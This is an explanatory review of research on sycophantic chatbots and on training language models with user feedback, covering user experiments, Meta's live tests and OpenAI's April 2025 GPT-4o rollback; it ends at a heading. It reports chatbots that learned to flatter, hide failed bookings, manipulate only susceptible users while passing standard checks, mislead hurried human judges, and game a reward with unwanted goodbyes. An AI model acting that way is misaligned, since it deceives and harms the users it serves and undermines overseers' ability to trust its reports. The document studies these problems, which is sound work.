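Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a model write an answer and then remove affirming language from it. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. After a single conversation, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the result from Cheng and colleagues, who asked people whether they themselves were in the right. But the two results suggest that some of the effect in the table came from the disapproving replies.

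The team's main trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people. Participants had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, except for a control group, which had none. They discussed questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to follow its advice. That advice was also more self-focused than the other chatbots' advice.

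The measured harm was small. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The researchers had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so repeating the trial would be more useful than usual. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, and did not differ from the neutral group in emotional well-being or in the main outcomes of feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility.

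People's preference for agreement was much larger than this. In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots, without labels, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

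A 54.6% share among three options is a stronger preference than 54.6% between two. The published test statistic implies that the other chatbots got about 25% and 20%. If each chatbot's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(score), as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the sycophantic chatbot would win about 70% of direct comparisons with either rival, a score gap of 0.8 to 1.0, compared with 0.2 in the muscle example. With a gap of 0.8, training at β = 5 would take a chatbot from being agreeable 30% of the time to 96%. This estimate is rough because people were choosing between whole conversations about personal problems.

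### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

Hall and Hart published a related experiment online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post written with AI assistance, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

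People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that explained their thinking in more depth. These are weaker measures of benefit than they may seem, because people who are challenged have to write more to defend their position, and feeling that they learned something doesn't mean they made a better decision.

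The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that eleven leading models sided with the user in 51% of disputes where the Reddit forum had ruled against the user. Neither result can show why models behave this way by default, because neither experiment varied how the models were trained.

Steve Rathje and colleagues separated what people enjoy from what changes their minds by having them discuss political issues with agreeable or disagreeable chatbots. In their third experiment, with 1,183 participants, some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or disputed what the person said, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. The researchers attributed this shift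 mainly to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. If this holds outside politics, a chatbot could keep much of what people enjoy about agreement while giving them evidence from both sides.

The effect on self-image reported in PsyPost's headline is less certain. Over three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that a sycophantic chatbot led people to rate themselves further above the average person than a neutral one did.

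### A task with a measurable result

Personal advice rarely has a right answer, but a program can be tested before and after someone tries to fix it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and had 10–15 minutes per program. The team varied which chatbot came first and which program it was paired with.

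Both chatbots relied on another model that read the student's question and listed any misconceptions in it. The researchers told the sycophantic chatbot to go along with these misconceptions, while the less sycophantic one usually corrected them without being told to. If a student wrongly thought a program was underfitting (too simple to capture the pattern in its data), the sycophantic chatbot would help the student fix underfitting.

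The researchers scored each repaired program on new data, where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant doing as well as if all the planted mistakes had been fixed. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the highly sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They asked both chatbots equally many misguided questions and followed advice about equally often, but the advice itself differed. Unhelpful reliance, such as adding irrelevant code after the chatbot had approved a mistaken idea, made up 47% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. One student spent several turns getting such code to run and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

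Even so, students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any differences, 12 of the 24 said no, five mentioned things such as formatting or depth of explanation, and only seven described anything related to sycophancy. Several students blamed themselves for the difference, saying they had asked the sycophantic chatbot worse questions.

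Unlike the people who had asked for personal advice, these students didn't prefer the agreeable chatbot; they rated the two equally. But a reward model that learned from those ratings would give both chatbots the same score, so training wouldn't favour the one that got the programs working. If the agreeable answers also happened to be a little longer or more cheerful, those features would determine which chatbot training favoured.

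Students did rate the less sycophantic chatbot higher on whether it had offered alternative ideas, whether their program had improved and how engaged they had been. They apparently had some idea of how the work had gone but didn't connect it with the chatbot's helpfulness. This is one reason to collect feedback after the outcome is known.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The list of misconceptions made one chatbot unusually good at correcting students and the other unusually thorough in agreeing with them. Students also had to write down their theories before they started, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with than an open question would. With 24 people, the experiment could also easily miss a modest difference in ratings.

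### When validation is what someone needs

People in the three-week trial felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the others, and that comfort is also a benefit. On a bad evening it may be all a person wants, and a heart then measures fairly directly whether the answer worked. A heart for the same warm reply is a much weaker measure of its value when someone is deciding whether to leave a partner.

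*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some people coping with trauma, poor mental health or isolation said they sought affirming answers for support, and the researchers argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Others found the praise irritating, and one person with health anxiety described how the chatbot's compliance kept them spiralling. The posts show that some people value validation, but not whether it helped them. People who post about ChatGPT are also not typical users.

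Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for two kinds of reply. "That sounds infuriating" validates a feeling, while "you were right to shout at her" endorses an action. A chatbot can give the first reply and still help someone reconsider what happened. *Managing Anger* (2026), which covers AI support after a frustrating event at work, presents emotional validation as a way to improve cognitive reappraisal, which means learning to see the event differently. Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied endorsement of actions, so they give no reason to stop a chatbot from acknowledging that someone is upset.

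Lee adds that a chatbot that always objects is as useless as one that always agrees, and that people might come to trust a challenging chatbot more with time. That didn't happen in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The sycophantic chatbot kept its lead over the challenging one, and people felt increasingly understood by it, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. The outcome could still be different after months of use, particularly if people have to live with the results of bad advice.

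### Training on simulated thumbs

In the experiments described so far, the chatbots stayed the same while people reacted to them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied what a chatbot learns from such reactions. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, so no real people were at risk. The team trained chatbots on these ratings with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, the method for single good-or-bad judgements described earlier. The conversations covered therapy-like support, booking help, advice about risky behaviour and political questions.

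The chatbots reliably learned to win approval by deceiving or manipulating the simulated users. In the booking conversations, for example, they learned to hide failed bookings, because a user who believes the trip is booked gives a better rating than one who hears about an error.

The researchers also tested whether a chatbot would treat easily influenced users differently. They made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible, and the conversations contained clues about which users these were. The chatbot learned to manipulate those users and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

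This follows from the way training works. Imagine that a manipulative reply earns 3 points more than an honest one from susceptible users and 3 points less from all the others. Averaged over everyone, manipulation costs the chatbot

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88 points

A chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would learn to avoid manipulation. But a policy sets probabilities separately for each conversation, so a chatbot that can detect which users are susceptible learns to treat them differently. If it starts out manipulating everyone 1% of the time, then at β = 2 it manipulates susceptible users 80% of the time and the rest almost never. Across all conversations, the rate rises only from 1% to 1.6%. A developer who read a hundred random conversations would probably see one or two manipulative replies both before and after training.

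Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but backfired in others by making the manipulation subtler.

These results show what training on such feedback can produce, but not how often products behave this way. The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harmful replies, and the simulated users rated conversations far more often than real users, who rarely do. Real users also talk to each other about their experiences, check their email for booking confirmations and stop using products that fail them. However, the susceptible users made up 2% of a small simulation. A company with hundreds of millions of users has far more people to learn from, and some of them will be as easily led as the simulated ones.

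Batu El and James Zou extended the idea to competition in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would choose over a rival's. In one sales test, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and in an election test, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were again language models, so the study supports the 2024 result but doesn't show how real people would react.

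### Training on hurried human judgements

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, both with known answers. They then gave real people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After training, people approved more of the models' answers, even though the models were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

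Approval can rise in this way because it has two parts:

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

where c is the share of answers that are correct, a is the share of correct answers that people accept, and f is the share of wrong answers that they accept. A developer hopes that training will raise c. Raising f improves the approval rate too, and may be easier for the model. If half the answers are correct both before and after training, and f rises by 24 points, approval rises by 12 points although the model has learned nothing useful about the task. In the experiment, wrong answers came with more persuasive support, and wrong programs became harder to check.

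Later work has weakened this evidence. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the paper's code in 2025 and reported on LessWrong that serious bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no support for the original claim. The reviewers, including Carroll, who had worked on the simulated-thumbs study, accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment doesn't establish that ordinary RLHF does so. The 24- and 18-point figures are therefore better read as results of one flawed setup than as estimates of what happens when companies train chatbots.

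### From a preference to a trained habit

The covariance formula for how training changes a habit also works for benefit, if g measures how much an answer benefits its reader. Whether training on approval makes answers more or less useful then depends on whether people tend to prefer the more useful answers. The experiments with people estimate this relationship for particular kinds of conversation. In advice to someone who has behaved badly, the better-liked answers seem to be less beneficial. In the debugging task, helpfulness ratings were almost unrelated to results. For ordinary factual questions, annotators' preference for truthful answers suggests that training on approval usually helps.

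A chatbot can therefore improve on average and still get worse in conversations where agreeing with the user is harmful. Suppose people prefer the more useful of two answers in 90% of conversations and the less useful one in the other 10%, with a reward gap of 1 each time. If the base policy gives both answers equally often, training at β = 2 raises the overall share of more useful answers from 50% to about 80%, and most users would be right to say that the chatbot had improved. But in the conversations where people prefer the less useful answer, that share falls from 50% to 12%.

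Neither kind of experiment covers every step from people's ratings to the effects of a chatbot's advice. Cheng, Ibrahim, Bo and their colleagues measured real people's reactions but didn't train a chatbot on them. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated people. Meta's live tests trained on the reactions of real users. To test all the steps together, a developer would have to train one version of a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and another without them, randomly assign new users to the two versions, and ask them months later how the advice had turned out.

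## Live tests at Meta of training on user reactions

Two papers from Meta come closest to a full test of training on user feedback. In both, the company changed how it trained a chatbot, gave the new version to randomly chosen users and measured what they did. Han and colleagues rewarded the Meta AI assistant for answers likely to receive a heart. Nie and colleagues developed AI characters for social chat, mostly using annotators' comparisons, but also tried thumbs and hearts as signals. Neither team asked users months later how the chatbot's advice had turned out.

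Both teams built on Llama 3 models. Meta has since launched another assistant (Hutchinson, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*, 2026), so the results describe earlier systems.

### Why hearts

Han and colleagues trained on users' reactions because they doubt that annotators are good stand-ins for users. They chose the heart because they wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive, and associated with user retention, but they don't claim that it measures satisfaction directly.

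To test whether reactions predicted retention, the researchers compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. After adjusting for factors such as how many prompts people had sent, a 10-point increase in the percentage of answers given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would mean about 31.6% stay.

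Ten percentage points is an enormous increase for a reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages. Meta's largest gain, a 28% rise in hearts, adds only 0.028 points. Even if hearts themselves made people stay, that gain would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Hearts probably don't have that effect, because people who already like a product both give hearts and come back. The retention figures are evidence that a heart is a sign of a contented user, but almost no evidence that a chatbot trained to collect hearts will keep more users.

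### What the heart predictor learned

The predictor was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that read up to ten earlier turns, the latest prompt and the answer. Of its million training examples, 10% had hearts, and answers with no reaction counted as a "no". On later conversations, it scored a randomly chosen answer with a heart above a randomly chosen answer without one about 85% of the time.

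Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the kinds of chat that attract hearts. Han and colleagues tested whether a model can still learn from single ratings to compare two answers to one prompt. They randomly discarded one answer from each of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

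This test was an easier problem than learning from hearts. Because the researchers discarded answers at random, every prompt was equally likely to get a good or a bad label, so recognising the topic didn't help predict the label, though it helps a lot with hearts. Every answer in the test had also been judged, whereas most answers without a heart never were.

The predictor was much more convincing as a forecasting tool. The team used it to score ten chatbots, none trained directly on hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live tests. Meta redacted the numbers on the chart, so the size of the forecasting errors is unknown.

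High-scoring answers were warm and empathetic, and often included a goodbye. The predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart, and filtering the training data for safety barely helped. Han and colleagues concluded that the predictor was probably only useful for improving tone, and relied on other rewards for the rest.

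### The live test

The team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward learned from annotators' side-by-side choices, with a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. They differed in the weight of the heart predictor, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

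| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in answer length | – | +1% | −2% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

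The 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million prompts. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people already gave the most hearts.

The heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. When a user expressed gratitude, the ordinary version wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while the heart-trained one wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Answers didn't get longer, probably because the predictor's scores were only weakly correlated with length (0.10), which the team had checked in advance.

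The smaller increase in hearts is less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues calculated statistical significance as if every prompt were independent, but Meta had randomised users, and one affectionate user might give twenty hearts. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simple case in which every user sends the same number of prompts, m. The variance of the average is then larger than the independent calculation implies by a factor of

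1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between reactions from the same user. The 9.7% increase had a p-value of 0.034, and a variance only 17% larger would push it above the usual threshold of 0.05. If users sent ten prompts each, a ρ of 0.02 would be enough. For the 28% increase, ρ would have to be nearly 0.9. The problem can be large in practice: Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe a test that seemed to need one week but needed four once they allowed for repeated observations of the same users.

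The predictor's average score rose by 18% with the lower weight and 33% with the higher one. Both figures fall within the margins of error for the live increases, even without widening those margins to account for repeated users. So there is no clear sign that training made the predictor overestimate how many hearts the chatbot would get. Users did give more hearts, and the problem was the other changes in the chatbot's behaviour.

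### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Many hearts come at the end of a conversation. A user gets what they wanted, writes "thanks, that's all", and puts a heart on the chatbot's goodbye. Both the goodbye and the heart happen because the user is satisfied and has decided to leave. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

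A predictor can't distinguish, from this pattern alone, between a farewell that prompted a heart reaction and one that merely coincided with it. A chatbot can add a goodbye to any message, but doing so won't make the user satisfied and ready to leave. If the predictor scores farewells highly, training makes them more common, including in conversations that nobody wanted to end.

The predictor didn't reliably learn to reward farewells only when the user was leaving, even though it could see the earlier conversation. In one example, a user had just greeted the chatbot, and the higher-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the weight of 0.3 said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also ended their answers with about half as many follow-up questions, such as offers of further help, which keep a conversation open.

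The word "bye" probably accounted for few of the extra hearts, although Han and colleagues call the farewells reward hacking. With a weight of 0.3, "bye" appeared in about 20,800 more messages per million. If each of those messages had twice the usual 0.1% chance of a heart, they would add about 21 hearts, out of an increase of 280. Unwanted goodbyes probably received fewer. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone or other ways of closing a conversation, so a developer who only banned "bye" would have kept most of it.

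A formula in Wang, Yang and colleagues' *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) helps to explain how hearts can increase without better answers. They treat a positive reaction as the product of two yes-or-no quantities:

reaction = satisfied × acts on it

Their main example is copying text. People often copy a good factual answer, but they rarely copy a line from an open-ended chat, even when they like it. Similarly, a warm farewell may prompt a satisfied person to press the heart button without making anyone more satisfied.

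Suppose 80% of answers satisfy the user and one in 800 satisfied users gives a heart, which produces Meta's rate of 0.1%. If one in 625 gave a heart instead, the rate would rise by the full 28%, to 0.128%, with nobody more satisfied. If every answer satisfied the user but satisfied users gave hearts as often as before, the rate would reach only 0.125%. Satisfaction comes in degrees, so this example doesn't prove that Meta's users were no happier, but a count of hearts can't show whether they were more satisfied or just more likely to give hearts.

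### The cost in helpfulness

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the lower heart weight and 16% with the higher one. These percentages have no clear meaning, because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. The 16% fall is a drop of 0.25 in the average score. For two answers with the average scores, the reward model therefore predicts that annotators would choose the ordinary version's answer about 56% of the time. The 4% fall is a drop of 0.07, for which the prediction is about 52%.

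Helpfulness might have fallen whatever the new reward was, because adding one with a weight of 0.3 cuts the helpfulness reward's share of the total from 70% to 54%. The fall therefore doesn't show that the things users love are unhelpful. A fourth version, with an irrelevant reward at the same weight, would have shown how much of the fall was due to hearts in particular. The team generally found that hearts went together with helpfulness but conflicted with safety.

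The test can't show whether users or annotators are better judges. The chatbots trained on heart reactions did better on hearts and worse on a score learned from annotators, as one would expect whichever group was right. A third measure, such as whether people finished what they had come to do, would be more useful.

### Four biases in thumbs data

Nie and colleagues were more cautious and gave user reactions only a supporting role. In a small study, the models that predicted thumbs-up ratings and whether users would continue the conversation ranked successive versions of the chatbot much as the annotator-trained reward model did, so these signals contained useful information. But the team identified four biases that made the signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

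One problem is that a thumbs-up can come later than the message that earned it. Users often ignore a clarifying question early in a conversation and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs comes to favour long answers over questions. If an immediate answer gets a thumbs-up 1% of the time, while a clarifying question gets none but leads to a better answer that gets one 2% of the time, asking is better over the whole conversation, but rewarding each message separately would favour answering straight away. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) raises the similar problem that users may request a revision at one stage and confirm at another that they have reached their goal, so their feedback shouldn't always count in the same way.

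Thumbs ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, when chatbots thank people and wish them good night. A model can learn to score these pleasantries highly, as the heart predictor did. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down also differs a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings by recognising what the user is doing without judging the answer. User signal models also relied too heavily on the mood of earlier turns. A user delighted by one answer may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre one that follows.

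The use and the user's earlier mood are the same for every answer to a given prompt, so they don't affect which answer scores highest if they simply add a fixed amount to every score. They matter when a developer compares scores between conversations. Nie and colleagues, for instance, kept the best answer to a prompt for further training only if its score passed a fixed threshold. With thumbs-based scores, such a threshold could fill the training set with answers from whatever uses attract the most thumbs-up.

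The team had a version of this problem even with annotators' preferences. To find difficult prompts for training, they chose those with the lowest average scores. This selected about four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because longer conversations received lower scores regardless of difficulty. They switched to prompts whose scores varied most between answers, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how much the scores vary.

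### Version 12

Nie and colleagues released eight versions to the public between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared each with the current version for seven days, usually giving each of the two 10% of traffic. Their two main measures were engagement breadth, the average share of the test's periods in which a user was active, and engagement depth, the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

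The table also shows the reward model's win rate, meaning how often it scored the new version's answer above the old one's. The team calculated this separately for prompts from the public and from internal testing. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% (n.s.) | +3.5% (n.s.) |
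| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% (n.s.) |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% (n.s.) | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% (n.s.) | +5.0% |

Each of the two measures rose in seven of the eight tests, and both rose in six. Some of the gains came from changes other than training on people's choices. The team credits image generation, introduced in version 9, with a 1.7% gain in breadth, equal to that version's entire gain on that measure.

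Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the worst live result. Nie and colleagues think training had pushed the chatbot towards answers where the reward model was unreliable, which is the over-optimisation described in the theory section. The low win rate on internal traffic fits this, since a real improvement should have carried over to both sets of prompts. The team used the pairwise reward model partly to guard against reward hacking, but it didn't detect the problem and gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic, higher than for any later version.

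The reward models were also poor at predicting annotators' choices in new conversations. One trained on comparisons up to 18 November 2024, a week before the release of version 12, correctly predicted 62% of choices in the next batch of finished conversations, but only 55% in conversations that annotators held themselves. Guessing would give 50%. Optimising hard against scores like these is risky even when the annotators' choices are sound.

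It is unclear how much user signals contributed to the failure. Nie and colleagues cite version 12, along with the four biases, as a reason for not training directly on user signals, but they don't make clear what part those signals played in that version's reward. They also mention its heavy use of emoji, yet their full results show emoji in 16.7% of its answers on internal prompts, less than in any of the first eight versions. The fall in depth was only just significant (95% interval −5.6% to −0.2%). The stronger evidence of a problem is that the reward model predicted a large improvement and none appeared.

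After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. They also restricted user signals to ranking candidate answers, and selected examples for further training from those answers. Ranking optimizes for the signals less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because it can only pick from answers the chatbot already gives.

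The team's own data only weakly support the 65% limit. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on user traffic, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and were among the most successful. Yet the paper says that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, and elsewhere gives a limit of 70%. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the failed version 12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with at most 11 for any other version. But a rule based on this one failure could easily miss another.

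### Emoji the reward model couldn't see

To stop a chatbot from overusing emoji, Nie and colleagues removed them all from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emoji couldn't raise an answer's score. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

The researchers attribute this to the earlier turns of the conversation. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so it is likely to use more emoji in a chat already full of them. They conclude that developers should both correct the reward model and clean the conversations used as prompts.

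Imitation explains why the chatbot used emoji at all, but doesn't fully explain why their number more than doubled, since the chatbot could already imitate earlier turns when training began. The covariance formula suggests another cause. If cheerful wording earns a high reward, and the chatbot tends to add emoji when it writes cheerfully, training will increase both, even though the reward model scores only the words. To separate the explanations, the team could have removed emoji from the earlier turns too and repeated the training.

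Some evidence supports cleaning the prompts. Earlier versions overused phrases such as "OMG", which appeared in about 4% of answers, and "mind blown", which appeared in about 3%. The team removed or reduced these phrases in both the example answers and the conversations used as prompts for reinforcement learning, and their frequency in live traffic fell by 60%. Because the team cleaned both at once, the effect of cleaning the prompts alone isn't known.

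Inherited style could also build up from one version to the next. A chatbot's answers become the earlier turns in the conversations used to train the next version, so if it picks up a habit, the next round of training will include more examples of it unless someone removes them.

### More engagement, or more benefit

Random assignment makes both papers unusually good evidence about behaviour. People who liked cheerful chatbots couldn't choose the cheerful version, so the training very probably caused the 28% increase in hearts. But Meta chose what to measure, published mostly percentage changes for engagement, and tested the social chatbot for only a week at a time. Some of the effect may wear off as people get used to the chatbot's new manner.

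Engagement depth also leaves out everyone who wasn't active during the test. If 100 people send 20 messages each, and a better version also attracts 10 casual users who send two each, average depth falls from 20 messages to 18.4, although nobody is using the chatbot less. A version that drives away casual users could show a rise for the same reason.

Retention is a tougher check than hearts because a user has to come back, whereas a heart may only reflect a moment's good mood. Han and colleagues used retention to choose hearts as their signal, but they don't report whether the heart-trained versions retained more people. They note that outcomes as distant as retention are much harder to predict from individual answers. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI chooses between new instructions for Ash, its mental health chatbot, mainly by whether users return the next day, after excluding candidates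 that do worse on safety or sycophancy. The researchers defend the measure partly by arguing that people have to keep using Ash before anyone can study its long-term clinical effects. That is a reasonable argument for measuring retention, but it doesn't establish whether the people who return are getting better.

People can also keep using a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with benefit or enjoyment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps, with a language model playing the user. In 37% of cases, the app responded with a manipulative message, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that it had something more to share. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the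 effect. The messages also made people more inclined to leave the app for good.

A one-week test could count the extra messages but miss the users who left later. There is no evidence that Meta's characters used these tactics, but the company's engagement measures wouldn't distinguish them from good conversation. Training on heart reactions had the opposite problem, encouraging the Meta AI assistant to end conversations too early.

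In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that sought a relationship with them to different degrees. Over a month, people grew more attached to the relationship-seeking chatbots, even as they found the relationship less rewarding. Distress at the thought of separation rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week on average, and faster among people whose chatbot sought a closer relationship. Many of these people might look like satisfied users in retention data.

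## Reports on two releases shaped by user approval

Meta's live tests compared versions of a chatbot that differed in one reward, so the researchers could trace changes in behaviour to that reward. Companies rarely publish such a comparison when a release goes wrong. Two releases went wrong publicly in April 2025, both after developers had tuned a model towards what people like. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. A version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta hadn't released took second place on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called.

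### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of unearned praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

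Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. Changing the prompt is quick but affects behaviour less than retraining does. On Monday the company began returning all users to an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, more specific explanation on 2 May, it said that besides adding the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the update changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier chats and added fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

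OpenAI stated those facts plainly, but called its account of how they produced sycophancy an early assessment. It believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's firmer account, OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

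Neither account includes an ablation, a test in which developers retrain the model without one part of the training to see its effect. Without that test, outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the reward based on thumbs ratings.

Even an ablation might not give a simple answer. Suppose the main reward is 0.35 higher for a correction than for an answer that agrees with a false belief, and each of three changes to training shifts that gap by 0.15 in favour of agreement. The base policy agrees 30% of the time, as in the muscle example, and training uses β = 10.

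| Changes included | Agreeing answer's reward minus the correction's | Agreeing share after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.35 | 1% |
| Any one | −0.20 | 5% |
| Any two | −0.05 | 21% |
| All three | +0.10 | 54% |

In this invented example, each of the three changes raises agreement by about 4 percentage points when tested alone, perhaps too little for an engineer to notice. Removing any one of them from the finished model cuts agreement by 33 points, so each would look like the main cause. The example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together, and why dividing the blame among them may not make sense.

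OpenAI described the version it went back to as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these updates included the restored version, which dated from March and was known internally as GG. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

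If GG was already sycophantic, the reward added in April can't be the whole explanation. Thumbs ratings may still have influenced GG in some other way, since OpenAI, in its first account, described them as a regular part of how it teaches models to behave.

The incident is much better evidence that such a failure can happen than of why it happened. A leading company applied its usual checks and still released a strikingly sycophantic chatbot in a product with 500 million weekly users, which no experiment with simulated users could have established.

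The episode is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because the April version was live for only a few days. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Many of these people talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months, so the April update alone can't explain their cases. A collection of cases also can't show how many of the crises would have happened without a chatbot.

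### Approval as both reward and release test

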